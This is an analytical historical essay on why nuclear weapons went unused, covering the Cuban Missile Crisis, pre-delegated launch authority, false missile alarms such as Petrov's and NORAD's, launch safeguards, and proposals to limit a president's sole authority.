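Khrushchev offered a way out of the crisis in his letter of 26 October 1962. He opened by crediting Kennedy with some "sense of responsibility". He compared the two of them to men pulling on a rope in which they had tied "the knot of war", until even the man who tied it could not undo it. He wrote that if the United States promised not to invade Cuba, Soviet military specialists would no longer need to be there. The American embassy in Moscow received the letter at 4:43 p.m., mid-morning in Washington, but the text only began to reach Washington after 6 p.m. there. Yakushkin told the Harvard Gazette that such delays may have helped by preventing quick reactions.

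By then Khrushchev was having second thoughts. His letter of 27 October, which Moscow broadcast by radio, also asked the Americans to remove their Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Sergei Khrushchev says that his father wrote the first letter after a report that an invasion was two days away, and regretted his haste when a second report said that the Americans had put it off. Morgan says instead that a newspaper column by Walter Lippmann, which proposed trading the missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba, prompted the new demand. If Sergei is right, Khrushchev made his first offer because he feared an invasion, and asked for more once that fear eased.

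Most of the ExComm wanted to ignore the second letter, but Kennedy kept coming back to the trade. He said they could hardly invade Cuba, "with all its toil and blood", when they could have removed the missiles by a deal, and that if this became part of the record "you don't have a very good war". He was thinking about the people who would die and about how he would look. His formal reply that evening took up only the offer of 26 October, but he privately sent his brother to promise the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the Jupiters would leave Turkey within four or five months, provided Moscow kept the promise secret.

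Khrushchev and his colleagues accepted Kennedy's terms on the morning of 28 October. According to Sergei Khrushchev, they hurried because they had heard that Kennedy would speak on television at five o'clock and mistakenly assumed that he would announce an invasion. American stations were actually planning to repeat his speech of 22 October. In his message that day, Khrushchev thanked Kennedy for his "realization of the responsibility which now devolves on you". Kennedy replied before the official text had reached him.

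### The evidence that responsibility mattered

Khrushchev's letter of 30 October 1962 to Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, is better evidence than the bargaining letters. Castro was furious about the withdrawal, and Khrushchev had to explain it. He wrote that refusing a deal would probably have led to a war that killed millions, and that the survivors "would have blamed the leaders" for failing to prevent it. That concern is almost exactly a sense of responsibility. But he was also defending an embarrassing retreat, and in the same letter he counted the losses that the Soviet Union would have suffered, which is the reasoning behind deterrence.

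The two men's actions support what they wrote. Blanton reads the notes of Khrushchev's meetings as showing that he gave up his gamble almost immediately after Kennedy's speech. He turned the ships around and told his commanders in Cuba not to use nuclear weapons without direct orders from Moscow. Kennedy had said he would attack any anti-aircraft site that shot down a U-2, but when one did so on 27 October, he did not retaliate.

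Both also accepted political damage, though Khrushchev suffered much more of it. He retreated in public and could not mention the Jupiters, and many historians date the beginning of his fall to that retreat. Kennedy avoided most of the damage by hiding his concession. Robert Kennedy handed back a Soviet letter that mentioned the deal, telling Dobrynin that its publication could do "irreparable harm to my political career". Adlai Stevenson, the UN ambassador, had proposed a missile trade, and two journalists accused him of wanting a new Munich. The president stayed silent, although one of the journalists was a friend who had shown him the article in advance.

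Kennedy may have been willing to trade the US missiles in Turkey for the Soviet missiles in Cuba publicly. On the night of 27 October he told Dean Rusk, his secretary of state, to prepare a fallback. Andrew Cordier, a dean at Columbia University and former UN official, would stand ready to ask the UN secretary-general to propose the trade in public, and Kennedy could then accept it. Khrushchev agreed to withdraw his missiles before the plan was needed. The plan is the best evidence that Kennedy preferred an open concession to war, but the only source for it is a letter Rusk wrote 25 years later.

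### How historians changed their minds

For about 25 years, the usual account of the crisis left out the secret trade. Kennedy's aides Theodore Sorensen and Arthur Schlesinger wrote the first big histories, and Schlesinger described Kennedy's handling of the crisis as "brilliantly controlled". Robert Kennedy's *Thirteen Days*, published after his murder in 1968, told a similar story. In these accounts, a firm and skilful president made the Soviet leader back down without giving up anything important.

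This version lost credibility as participants met and governments released documents. Rusk's letter about the Cordier plan came out at a conference in Florida in 1987. At a conference in Moscow in 1989, Dobrynin challenged Sorensen over the Jupiters, and Sorensen admitted cutting an explicit reference to the deal from *Thirteen Days*. New files on Operation Mongoose, the covert American campaign against Castro's government, led McNamara to say at the same conference that in Cuba's place he might have expected an invasion too. In Havana in 1992, the Soviet general Anatoly Gribkov mentioned in passing that Soviet forces in Cuba had been equipped with tactical (short-range battlefield) nuclear weapons. McNamara interrupted the translator to check that he had heard correctly. The ExComm tapes and the notes of Khrushchev's meetings became public in the 1990s, and the story of the submarines came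 out at a conference in Havana in 2002.

Blanton concludes that the world avoided disaster only by "luck and restraint", and Morgan calls the outcome a dangerous draw. The new evidence made both leaders look more cautious than earlier accounts had, and their situation much worse. Bundy published his more reassuring judgement of the risk in 1988, four years before Americans learned about the tactical weapons.

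### The men who held back had made the crisis

Both leaders helped create the danger from which they then retreated. Some of Khrushchev's aides and Cuban officials advised him to announce a shipment of conventional arms and a defence treaty with Cuba, but he secretly sent strategic missiles instead. Kennedy had backed the failed invasion at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, and on the day he learned of the missiles, he and his brother wanted new sabotage raids on Cuba. The sociologist Glaeser (2025), in *Driving Toward Nuclear War*, calls it a scandal that they went to the brink for "relatively minor strategic and political gains". The Soviet Union expected to have an adequate long-range missile force within a few years, and McNamara thought the missiles in Cuba barely changed the balance.

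A defender of the claim can reply that neither man saw the danger until October. Khrushchev had put up with American Jupiter missiles in Turkey and expected Kennedy to put up with Soviet missiles in Cuba. Kennedy was no better at seeing the other side's position. On 16 October he compared the deployment to putting American missiles in Turkey, apparently forgetting that he had done so. If this is right, the first condition, recognition of the danger, was not met in May, and the leaders' sense of responsibility began to restrain them once they recognized it.

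The reply is only half convincing, because Khrushchev knew that he was taking a large risk. According to Morgan, he pictured brinkmanship as a glass filled until the water stands slightly above the rim without spilling. He meant to go very close to war and trusted himself to stop. He did stop, out of a sense of responsibility, but only after he had used up most of the margin for error.

On the American side, Glaeser traces the danger to elections. An American president makes foreign policy but also has to win votes, so a decision about Cuba is also a campaign move. After 1945 each party tried to look tougher on communism than the other, which strengthened the public feeling that both were appealing to. Kennedy had done this himself in 1960. He blamed the Republicans for losing Cuba and for letting the Soviet Union get ahead in missiles, and he kept making the missile charge after the Defense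 Department told him it was false. In 1962 the Republicans did the same to him. With congressional elections due in November, they accused him of ignoring a Soviet build-up in Cuba, and he answered with public warnings. Once the missiles appeared, he could neither accept them nor openly trade for them without serious political damage. He had to get them out, and if the blockade failed, invasion was the next step.

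Glaeser's most vivid evidence is a taped exchange on the eve of the blockade. Robert Kennedy told his brother that he would have faced impeachment if he had done nothing, and the president agreed. The two were reassuring each other about a decision already made, so the tape does not prove that fear of impeachment caused it. The secrecy of the trade is stronger evidence, since Kennedy would not have needed to hide a harmless concession if voters would have approved of it. But the secrecy also shows the limit of political pressure, because Kennedy got around it by lying about what he had done.

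### What the two leaders did not control

Khrushchev told Kennedy in his letter of 27 October that Soviet officers held the missiles in Cuba and that "any accidental use of them" was therefore impossible. That same day, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American plane without asking Moscow.

Glaeser has a second explanation that covers such events. He thinks that they follow from the way armies work in a crisis and that calling them accidents understates how predictable they are:

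1. In peacetime, soldiers live by routine, and orders from the top carry the most weight.
2. In the field, communications become unreliable and the fear of attack becomes real. The officer nearby now matters more than the distant leader.
3. Commanders have to give crews the physical ability to fire long before any leader authorises them to do so. A submarine has it from the moment it leaves port.
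4. Crews who cannot reach their superiors act on what they think their orders mean.
5. The leader on the other side assumes that his opponent ordered the act, and answers it as a deliberate move.

The shooting down of the U-2 followed every step in the chain except the last. A battery in eastern Cuba tracked the plane, and the crew expected an invasion at any hour. In air defence, a reconnaissance flight usually means that bombers will follow. General Issa Pliyev, the Soviet commander on the island, could not be found, so a deputy gave the order to fire. The missile killed the pilot, Major Rudolph Anderson. According to Morgan, Khrushchev had forbidden such attacks. Khrushchev's son says that Moscow had neither ordered nor clearly prohibited them, and he names a different deputy. Moscow told the officers that they had been too hasty but punished nobody. In Washington, many of Kennedy's advisers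 thought that the Kremlin had decided to escalate. The last step would have been for Kennedy to agree and bomb the site.

Another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace near Alaska on the same day. Soviet fighters went up to intercept it, and the American fighters sent to protect it carried nuclear air-to-air missiles. Kennedy commented that there is always somebody "who doesn't get the word".

That night the Soviet submarine B-59 surfaced near American destroyers with its batteries empty and its crew fainting from the heat. It carried one nuclear torpedo. American ships had been dropping practice depth charges as a signal to surface, but the code explaining the signal probably never reached the submarine's captain, Valentin Savitsky. When the story became public in October 2002, Blanton told reporters that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", as quoted in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers: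 Annihilation narrowly averted*.

The later evidence is less clear. In an account that the National Security Archive (2022) published in English, Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, described planes flying just above the conning tower, searchlights, and more than 300 shells fired around the boat. Other submariners say that Savitsky thought war had begun, called for an emergency dive and ordered his crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. He could not get down the ladder quickly because a signals officer was in the way. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and calmed him, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. None of the men who described Savitsky's order saw the exchange on the tower, and Arkhipov did not mention a nuclear weapon or his own part. Morgan now rates B-59 as less close to firing than earlier writers thought, but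 it was still much closer than any leader knew.

The tactical weapons worry Morgan more. The Soviet Union sent 164 nuclear warheads to Cuba, 60 for the strategic missiles and 104 for shorter-range weapons, including 80 for cruise missiles. The Americans assumed that the strategic missiles had warheads nearby but did not know about the other 104. On 26 October the head of the CIA showed Kennedy a photograph of a short-range launcher and pointed out that it could fire either conventional or nuclear rounds, but nobody followed this up. A lieutenant and a couple of technicians could launch one of the cruise missiles, and the warheads had no locks. Pliyev at first had pre-delegated authority to use the tactical weapons against a landing, but Khrushchev withdrew it during the crisis.

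These episodes are strong evidence against the second condition, the leader's control of the decision. In some of them, though, losing control frightened both leaders, and their fear helped to end the crisis. Khrushchev said later that the news of the U-2 convinced him that the missiles had to go, because if one general could fire an anti-aircraft missile today, another might launch a ballistic missile tomorrow. In that case, losing control strengthened his sense of responsibility. But this can happen only if the leader finds out in time. Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev knew what was happening aboard B-59, and there, as in the false alarms of 1979 and 1983, restraint depended on an officer's judgement.

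### Castro's letter

Castro also thought he was doing his duty. On 26 October, expecting an American attack within 24 to 72 hours, he went to the Soviet embassy to dictate a message to Khrushchev. If the Americans invaded to occupy the island, he said, that would be the moment to "eliminate this danger forever" in an act of legitimate self-defence, however "harsh and terrible the solution". He closed by wishing Khrushchev success with the "great responsibilities which are in your hands".

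Exactly what Castro was proposing is open to some argument. When the ambassador asked whether he meant that Moscow should launch first, Castro answered that he did not want to say so directly. The archivists who summarised his telegram for a digital archive thought it suggested retaliation for an attack on Cuba. Khrushchev read it as a call to strike first, and his reply left out Castro's condition that the Americans had to invade. Even on the mildest reading, Castro was asking Moscow to use nuclear weapons in response to an invasion that might have been entirely conventional.

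Castro did not expect Cuba to survive. At a meeting in 1992, he told McNamara that everyone there had been resigned to the idea "that we would disappear". *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 55* (The Nation, 2017), written by the meeting's organisers, insists that he was rational, given what he believed. He was convinced that Washington had already decided to destroy his revolution, though McNamara later told him that it had not.

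A defender of the claim could say that Castro had no authority over the weapons, and that a leader who must give the order feels the responsibility differently. That may be true. According to an article in The Nation, the Cubans would have used the weapons if they had controlled them, but nobody can know. Castro was also wrong about American plans, and with better information his sense of duty might have led him to favour restraint. This defence saves the claim only for well-informed leaders, and Kennedy, Khrushchev and Castro were all poorly informed in October 1962.

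The fourth condition is that a leader's duty must count against the act. Khrushchev's did by late October, but in May his commitment to Cuba had been a reason to send the missiles. Even as he retreated, he told Kennedy that the Soviet Union would not "abandon our responsibility to help the Cuban people", and he then explained to Castro that this was "a very serious warning" to the enemy. Castro and Khrushchev both thought of themselves as answerable for their people's lives, but they disagreed on the factual question of whether Cuba could still be saved.

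### If the trade had failed

Kennedy had told the military to be ready to begin air strikes on 29 or 30 October, with an invasion to follow. How much his sense of responsibility can explain the outcome depends partly on what he would have done if Khrushchev had said no. Morgan thinks he intended to attack. Glaeser thinks an invasion more likely than not, because the few advisers who might have supported more talks would have had trouble working together and were allies of Stevenson, whom the Kennedys disliked. The Cordier plan and Kennedy's refusal to retaliate for the loss of the U-2 suggest that he might have held back. He had drawn back each time force was the next step, so Glaeser's odds seem a little high, but another refusal from Moscow would have put him under more pressure than he had yet faced.

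The consequences of an American attack are also uncertain. About 43,000 Soviet troops were in Cuba, several times the American estimate, and three cruise missiles with warheads about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb were in position near the American base at Guantánamo. General Nikolai Beloborodov, who looked after the warheads, later wrote that tactical nuclear weapons were the only way to repel a massive assault. Yet the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022) also quotes him as saying that using them would have been "the beginning of the end" and that only madmen could start a nuclear war. He may have believed both. Khrushchev had ordered his commanders to wait for orders from Moscow, but communications were poor and bombing might have cut them off.

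The crisis is good evidence that two leaders who dreaded nuclear war worked hard to avoid it and gave up things they wanted, but it is much weaker evidence about why. Fear of retaliation and a sense of responsibility appear together in their letters, sometimes in the same paragraph, and Robin Markwica, in a study that Morgan discusses, finds that fear influenced four of Khrushchev's eight main decisions. The settlement also does not show that the two men would still have reached one after a few more days of blockade and overflights. Kennedy could have ordered the invasion with a clear sense of his responsibility for the result, without knowing that his troops would be landing within range of nuclear weapons.

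## When someone other than the leader could decide

In Cuba, General Pliyev had permission to use nuclear weapons without asking Moscow until Khrushchev withdrew it. American commanders had similar permission in some form from 1956 until 1992. These arrangements matter as much as anything a president wrote in a diary when judging whether the second condition holds, that the decision is the leader's.

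### Eisenhower's permission in advance

In the 1950s a Soviet surprise attack might have killed the president before he could order a response. The United States had almost no early warning and no efficient way to send the president's nuclear orders to the forces. North Korea's sudden invasion of the South in 1950 had revived memories of Pearl Harbor, and the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon in 1953. Knight-Boyle quotes Eisenhower asking his National Security Council, in February 1956, whether a commander whose radar showed "a flock of enemy bombers" about to attack him would not use every weapon he had.

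That April, Eisenhower allowed air-defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. In 1959 he went further and let certain senior commanders order nuclear use after a major attack if they had no time or no way to reach the president. He worried about giving them too much freedom and reviewed the drafts himself. Kos and Gibbons suggest that his own years as a commander made him more comfortable with delegating.

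Eisenhower pre-delegated authority to use nuclear weapons because he felt responsible for the country's defence even after his own death. But this meant that non-use also depended on a handful of officers, who would be acting under attack with their communications cut. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, newly arrived at the White House, warned Kennedy that a commander who could not reach him "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy left the arrangement in place. *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020) says he did not want to go against a major military decision by Eisenhower, who had commanded D-Day.

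Johnson approved revised pre-delegation instructions in March 1964. During that year's election campaign, his opponent, Barry Goldwater, talked about pre-delegation in public, and Johnson denied that any such authority existed. Bundy advised him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson never corrected the record. In the same campaign, he said that no president can divest himself of the responsibility for nuclear use. The instructions he had signed a few months earlier would do exactly that in an emergency, so the speech is much weaker evidence than it looks.

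If the president died or disappeared during an attack, the instructions also called for a "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China, regardless of which country had attacked and even if the attack was conventional or accidental. Johnson's advisers raised this with him in October 1968. "This was dangerous," Walt Rostow, his national security adviser, told him. The new instructions allowed a limited response against the country responsible, and ruled out a nuclear reply to a conventional attack.

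Later governments withdrew the remaining permissions as warning systems and communications improved. Robert Kehler, the former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officials gradually recognised that "the risks outweighed the benefits". The last formal permission, for low-yield weapons in air defence, appears to have ended in 1992. No major attack ever brought these permissions into force, so nobody knows how the commanders would have used them.

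### War plans that presidents could not change

Presidents who kept the decision for themselves still had to choose from what the planners offered. The first joint war plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), took effect in April 1961. Burr describes a Joint Chiefs of Staff report that estimated an attack by the full force would kill 54 per cent of the Soviet population and about 104 million people in China. The planners wanted 95 per cent assurance of destroying anything that directly threatened the United States, so they aimed two or more weapons at some targets. They also assigned every weapon the services gave them, because nobody had the job of asking how many the plan needed. Even so, an American first strike would have severely damaged only about 42 per cent of the Soviet Union's long-range nuclear forces.

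Kennedy asked for a choice of attacks of different sizes. According to the National Security Archive's *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill*, planners included five alternatives in the next version of the war plan, but few people took the smaller ones seriously. Nixon's 1974 order had no effect on the 1976 plan. Carter asked for "flexible sub-options" in July 1980, six months before he left office, and Reagan issued his own guidance the following year.

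One reason so little changed is that civilians could not see the plan. Franklin Miller, who became director of strategic forces policy at the Pentagon in October 1981, said that when the defense secretary's staff asked about it, an assistant secretary had to sign the request. It then went to the director of the Joint Staff and on to the planners at Strategic Air Command's headquarters in Nebraska. Months later, Miller said, the answer came back that the civilians had "no need to know". A participant quoted by the Naval Submarine League recalled that "rarely did we experience any exchange of ideas" between the civilians who wrote the guidance and the staff who wrote the plan.

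The resistance was strategic as well as bureaucratic. Under Nixon, sceptics doubted that anyone could control a nuclear war once it had begun, according to *The Nixon Administration, the 'Horror Strategy,' and the Search for Limited Nuclear Options*, and some Pentagon officials thought smaller options would make nuclear use more likely. Kennedy had also doubted that a nuclear war could be controlled. James Schlesinger, Nixon's defense secretary, replied in his 1974 report to Congress that the country needed choices "other than suicide or surrender", a phrase quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Schlesinger's Limited Nuclear Options* (2006).

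In 1985 responsibility for nuclear targeting moved to Miller's office, and his team could finally compare the plan with what presidents had asked for. Kos and Gibbons credit the team with making sure Reagan had options well short of total war. Under George H. W. Bush, the team reviewed the whole target list and concluded that 3,500 strategic weapons would be enough. According to Burr, civilians did not review the plan thoroughly until the end of the Cold War. So for about a quarter of a century, presidents had sole authority over a war plan that they had tried and failed to change.

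Officers who ignored presidents' requests for smaller strike options may have helped to keep the weapons unused, though that was not their purpose. A president whose smallest realistic strike would kill millions has a strong reason not to strike at all. But if a war had started anyway, the same obstruction could have turned a president's wish for one limited strike into the destruction of several countries.

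### The alarms of 1979 and 1980

Other people can also decide before the leader does, because they judge whether an attack is happening. On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed 1,400 incoming Soviet missiles. Eight minutes later, the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US and Canadian warning command, concluded that an attack was under way, according to documents published by the National Security Archive.

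The officers had good reason to believe the warning. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) explains that their screens showed the pattern they expected from an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles, and that the warning did not look like a fault in one place. Someone had played a training tape by mistake, according to the television station WTXL (2017). Officers uncovered the error by checking with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no missiles.

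Carter took no part. In the best-known account, his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, woke at three in the morning to a call from his military assistant, William Odom, who reported about 250 missiles. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* says that Brzezinski was about to call the president when he learned that the alarm was false. Unredacted's *False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States* (2012) shows that the story comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, who heard it from Brzezinski. Documents released in 2020 cast doubt on whether the call happened as Brzezinski told it, so the story is poor evidence of how close the decision came to reaching Carter.

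Odom certainly received one such call a month earlier. At four in the morning on 3 October, the Pentagon told him that a submarine had launched a missile off the coast of Oregon. He later told Brzezinski that the call made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

The warning computers failed again the next summer because of a 46-cent chip. On 3 June 1980 screens at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. Stephen Schwartz writes in *On June 3, 1980* that bomber crews started their engines and launch officers for 1,000 land-based missiles prepared to receive an order. NORAD's duty officers took three minutes to establish that the alarm was false. Three days later the computers produced almost identical data and some crews started their engines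 again, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

Harold Brown, the defense secretary, told Carter that he considered the situation "very serious". Marshal Shulman, an adviser at the State Department, had been more troubled by the people than by the machines. He wrote after the November alarm that such alerts were not rare and that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me". His remark is evidence against the idea that anyone near nuclear weapons must feel the weight of them. But the officers did not need to feel it to get the answer right, because they had a second set of instruments and a procedure that required them to check it.

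### Petrov and Able Archer

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow, where a new satellite system monitored American launches. Relations with Washington were very bad because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier. The system reported one missile and then four more. Petrov had no other instruments to check in time. Ground radar could not yet confirm or rule out the launches, because missiles so far away would still have been below the horizon.

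Petrov had a few minutes to tell his superiors what the warning meant, and he told them it was false. He reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. He later said he had been at most half sure. The satellites had in fact registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket engines. There is no sign that anyone consulted Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader. But Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might well have waited for the radar before acting, so calling him the man who saved the world probably overstates his role.

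Six weeks later NATO ran Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Some Soviet air units in Eastern Europe went on alert, apparently in case the exercise was cover for an attack. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, noticed signs of the alert. His commander asked whether to raise American readiness, and Perroots advised him to wait. He had more time than Petrov but only fragmentary information. Neither Reagan nor Andropov is known to have taken part in the decision.

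A secret American review concluded in 1990 that the officers had done the right thing by instinct, since nobody had told them how frightened Soviet leaders might be. Historians still disagree about whether those leaders ever believed an attack was coming. If they did, raising the American alert would have given them the confirmation they were looking for.

### What a subordinate's restraint proves

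Petrov's conduct gives the claim some indirect support. He knew a wrong answer could help start a war, and he did not accept the alarm as real. If an engineer responded to that burden with caution, it is more believable that presidents do too.

But the claim is about leaders, and no leader decided anything in these incidents. Bundy and others argued that the office sobers the person who holds it, and Petrov held no such office. If the claim were extended to cover him, restraint would depend on nine heads of government and everyone who reads a warning screen, on every shift, being responsible people.

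Petrov had to decide whether the missiles existed, while a president who trusts the warning has to decide whether to kill people in return. An equally conscientious officer could have reported the attack as real, thinking his duty was to pass on what the system showed and let his superiors judge. Petrov's best clue that the alarm was false was the small number of missiles, because he expected a real war to begin with a huge attack. The same reasoning would have misled him at NORAD in 1979, when the screens falsely showed a huge attack.

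Subordinates have much less room for judgement once an order has come down. A squadron of fifty American land-based missiles has five launch crews of two officers each. The crews "vote" by turning their keys, and Knight-Boyle explains that two votes are enough to launch, so six of the ten officers could refuse and the missiles would still launch. The crews do not know why the order was given. Peter Feaver, a political scientist who has served on the National Security Council staff, told the Senate that officers presume an order is legal if it comes through the proper channels. So although a subordinate's sense of responsibility can stop a false alarm before it reaches the president, it offers very little protection against a president who wants to fire.

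### When officials doubted the president

Senior officials have twice tried to provide that protection themselves. In the summer of 1974, as Watergate was ending Nixon's presidency, Schlesinger grew alarmed by Nixon's behaviour. He told military officials to inform him or Henry Kissinger before acting on "any emergency order coming from the president". Kos and Gibbons point out that Schlesinger had no legal power to enforce this.

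General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 and again in January 2021 to say that no American attack was coming. American intelligence had reported that Chinese leaders feared one in Trump's last months. After a mob of Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol on 6 January, Milley also advised officers in the nuclear command system to call him if an order came from the president. He had told Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, that he was not in the chain of command but was in the "chain of communication".

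The evidence does not establish that these episodes were near misses, though they are often described that way. Nobody has shown that Nixon was about to order a nuclear strike, and Milley told Congress he was certain that Trump did not intend to attack China. The calls were ordinary crisis management, and Milley said that the defense secretary had directed him to reassure Beijing. But the episodes do show that two people who knew the president and the launch system well were unwilling to rely on the president's sense of responsibility, which is some evidence that the office does not reliably produce one.

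It is doubtful that their precautions would have worked, because the officers had no duty to follow either instruction and a determined president could have ordered them to ignore it. In a proposal that Knight-Boyle discusses, Richard Betts and the legal scholar Matthew Waxman call any solution "unreliable" if it needs the military to disobey orders without clear legal backing. Such a solution would also let generals decide when an elected president may be obeyed.

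Other insiders are less worried. CNAS's *The President (Probably) Isn't Going To Nuke Anything This Week* (2021) rejects the idea that presidents can use nuclear weapons in any way they like. Kehler thinks officers would have time to question a president who called unexpectedly when no missiles were in the air. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner for the Joint Chiefs, thinks much the same about a president who "went crazy", but says there is little protection against one who is "erratic in a war".

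War also makes a legal objection harder to sustain. Weaver thinks, for example, that a strike could be lawful if the president's advisers could show that it would kill 7 million Russian civilians but save 170 million American ones. An officer who wanted to refuse on legal grounds would have to dispute that forecast with the president under time pressure.

### Custody, locks and the hotline

Engineers and officials have done much more to prevent unauthorised launches than to prevent unwise orders. They call their problem "always/never", meaning that the weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never otherwise. As a first safeguard, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave custody of the bombs to a civilian commission. In July 1948 Truman told his defense secretary that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one. Bombs then had no locks, so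 anyone who held one could have set it off. Truman relaxed his position on custody during the Korean War, and the government needed another way to keep control.

Kennedy ordered coded switches, called permissive action links, for the American nuclear weapons stationed with NATO forces. The switches were meant to stop what he called an "individual psychotic", or American or allied troops under the strain of battle, from using the weapons without authorisation. His administration also introduced the two-person rule, under which nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon and everyone with access must pass a screening programme. Submarine missiles were the last to get coded controls, which the Pentagon finished fitting only in 1997. Until then, a crew that had lost contact with its commanders was technically able to launch, as the officers of B-59 had been in 1962.

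The hotline lets a leader address the other side's fears. Kennedy and Khrushchev had waited hours for each other's letters, and in June 1963 their governments agreed to a direct teleprinter link. They chose text over speech because it left less room for misunderstanding. A further agreement in 1976 covered urgent messages about nuclear incidents. A leader can use the link to say that a launch was a mistake, but only after finding out about it.

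Locks and the two-person rule do much to meet the second condition, because they make a subordinate's conscience or temper matter less. They also make more depend on the president, who is not always available. Bill Clinton reportedly lost his identification card for months. When a gunman shot Reagan in March 1981, hospital staff put the president's clothes in a bag with his card inside, and the FBI later retrieved it from the rubbish. That afternoon the defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, raised the readiness of the bomber crews. The secretary of state, Alexander Haig, argued with him about it and then told reporters, "I am in charge here." The constitution did not put him in charge, and he was not in the nuclear chain of command.

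### The argument over sole authority

Kennedy once said it was "insane" that two men on opposite sides of the world could decide to end civilisation. In a 2023 poll, 61 per cent of Americans were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. Reformers mostly want to limit first use, a nuclear strike when no enemy has used nuclear weapons, but would leave the president free to retaliate.

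- A bill from Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, reintroduced in January 2025, would forbid a first strike unless Congress approved it.
- A bill that Representative Scott Peters introduced that May would make the defense secretary certify to Congress that an order for a first strike was valid and legal.
- Betts and Waxman would have the defense secretary confirm that an order is valid and the attorney general confirm that it is lawful, except when the country is under attack.

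The case for such rules is that a president considering first use normally has time to consult, and one person's mood, illness or misunderstanding should not be enough to start a nuclear war. Involving a second person would also make it less important that every future president has the right character, which is the part of the claim that historical evidence can least guarantee. Kos and Gibbons favour the milder step of having a few members of Congress join the discussion before any first use.

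Critics reply that a consent rule would slow retaliation and so weaken deterrence. An enemy might hope to kill the second official, or count on the two disagreeing. A brief from CSIS, a Washington think tank, records the worry that limits on the president would add complexity and uncertainty, delay the response to an imminent attack and make American promises less credible. This is a serious objection to requiring two people's consent for retaliation, but it has much less force against a rule that applies only to first use, because no incoming missiles would limit the time to decide.

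First use is hard to define. If intelligence suggests that an enemy is about to launch, officials could disagree over whether a strike counts as first use, just when they need to decide quickly. A president already at war would also claim the right, as commander-in-chief, to choose the weapons. Dumbacher, who has worked on nuclear policy in government, notes that countries under American protection want the United States to remain willing to use nuclear weapons against an enemy that inflicts extreme damage on them, even if that enemy has not used them. If these countries lost confidence in that, some might build their own nuclear weapons, and the world would have to rely on the restraint of more leaders.

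Knight-Boyle adds that a defense secretary would be a weak check because the president can appoint someone loyal. That is a fair warning, but Schlesinger and Milley both tried to check the presidents who had appointed them, Nixon and Trump. They acted without a legal basis, and a law would have given them at least some authority.

Other proposals would leave the decision to the president alone but allow more time for it. William Perry, a former defense secretary, and Tom Collina, a nuclear policy analyst, want to take land-based missiles off alert and end the option to launch on warning, so that a false alarm like those of 1979 and 1980 could not lead to a launch within minutes. Weaver objects that the missiles' guidance systems were built to run continuously and often fail to restart. He also fears that in a crisis each side would race to put its missiles back on alert, and that whichever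 finished first would be tempted to strike first. Dumbacher describes another idea, "decide under attack", in which the president would choose a response at once but order the military to delay it until a set time. She thinks the military is unlikely to adopt it.

Dumbacher thinks the rules for retaliation are unlikely to change but sees checks on first use as promising, although few members of Congress have signed on to the bills. Knight-Boyle finds drawbacks in every proposal and suggests that sole authority may be the best system available as long as the weapons exist, which she sees as a reason to get rid of them. Dumbacher has the better case on first use, where delay does little harm and the danger of one person's error is greatest. But a president could cancel any procedure a predecessor adopted, and Knight-Boyle doubts that any president will ever choose to limit their own power.

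## Other explanations for nuclear restraint

No president has ordered a nuclear strike since sole authority became formal policy in 1948. But a president who felt no responsibility for the result might also have held back for fear of retaliation, for lack of a good target, or because allies would object. Since non-use looks the same from outside whatever the cause, separating the causes requires finding situations in which they would lead a government to act differently.

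### Where the explanations disagree

Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button*, compared five explanations: deterrence, practicality, precedent, reputation and ethics. Practicality means that conventional weapons would do the job as well or better. Precedent is the fear that other states would later copy the attack, and reputation is the fear that people would condemn it. The nuclear taboo is the strictest form of the ethical explanation. With a sense of responsibility added, the causes hold and fail under different conditions:

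| Cause of restraint | When it should hold | When it should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | The enemy or its ally could retaliate with nuclear weapons | Nobody could retaliate, or the leader expects to disarm the enemy first |
| Practicality | Conventional weapons would work as well | A nuclear weapon would clearly work better, for example against a deep bunker |
| Reputation | Allies, voters or other governments would condemn the attack | They would approve of it, or never learn who did it |
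| Precedent | The leader fears that others would copy the attack | Another state has already broken the tradition, or the leader cares only about the present war |
| Nuclear taboo | Always, however small the weapon and whoever the enemy | Only when people stop sharing the prohibition |
| Sense of responsibility | The leader expects to cause deaths that he or she could not justify | The leader thinks the attack would save more lives, or does not feel answerable |

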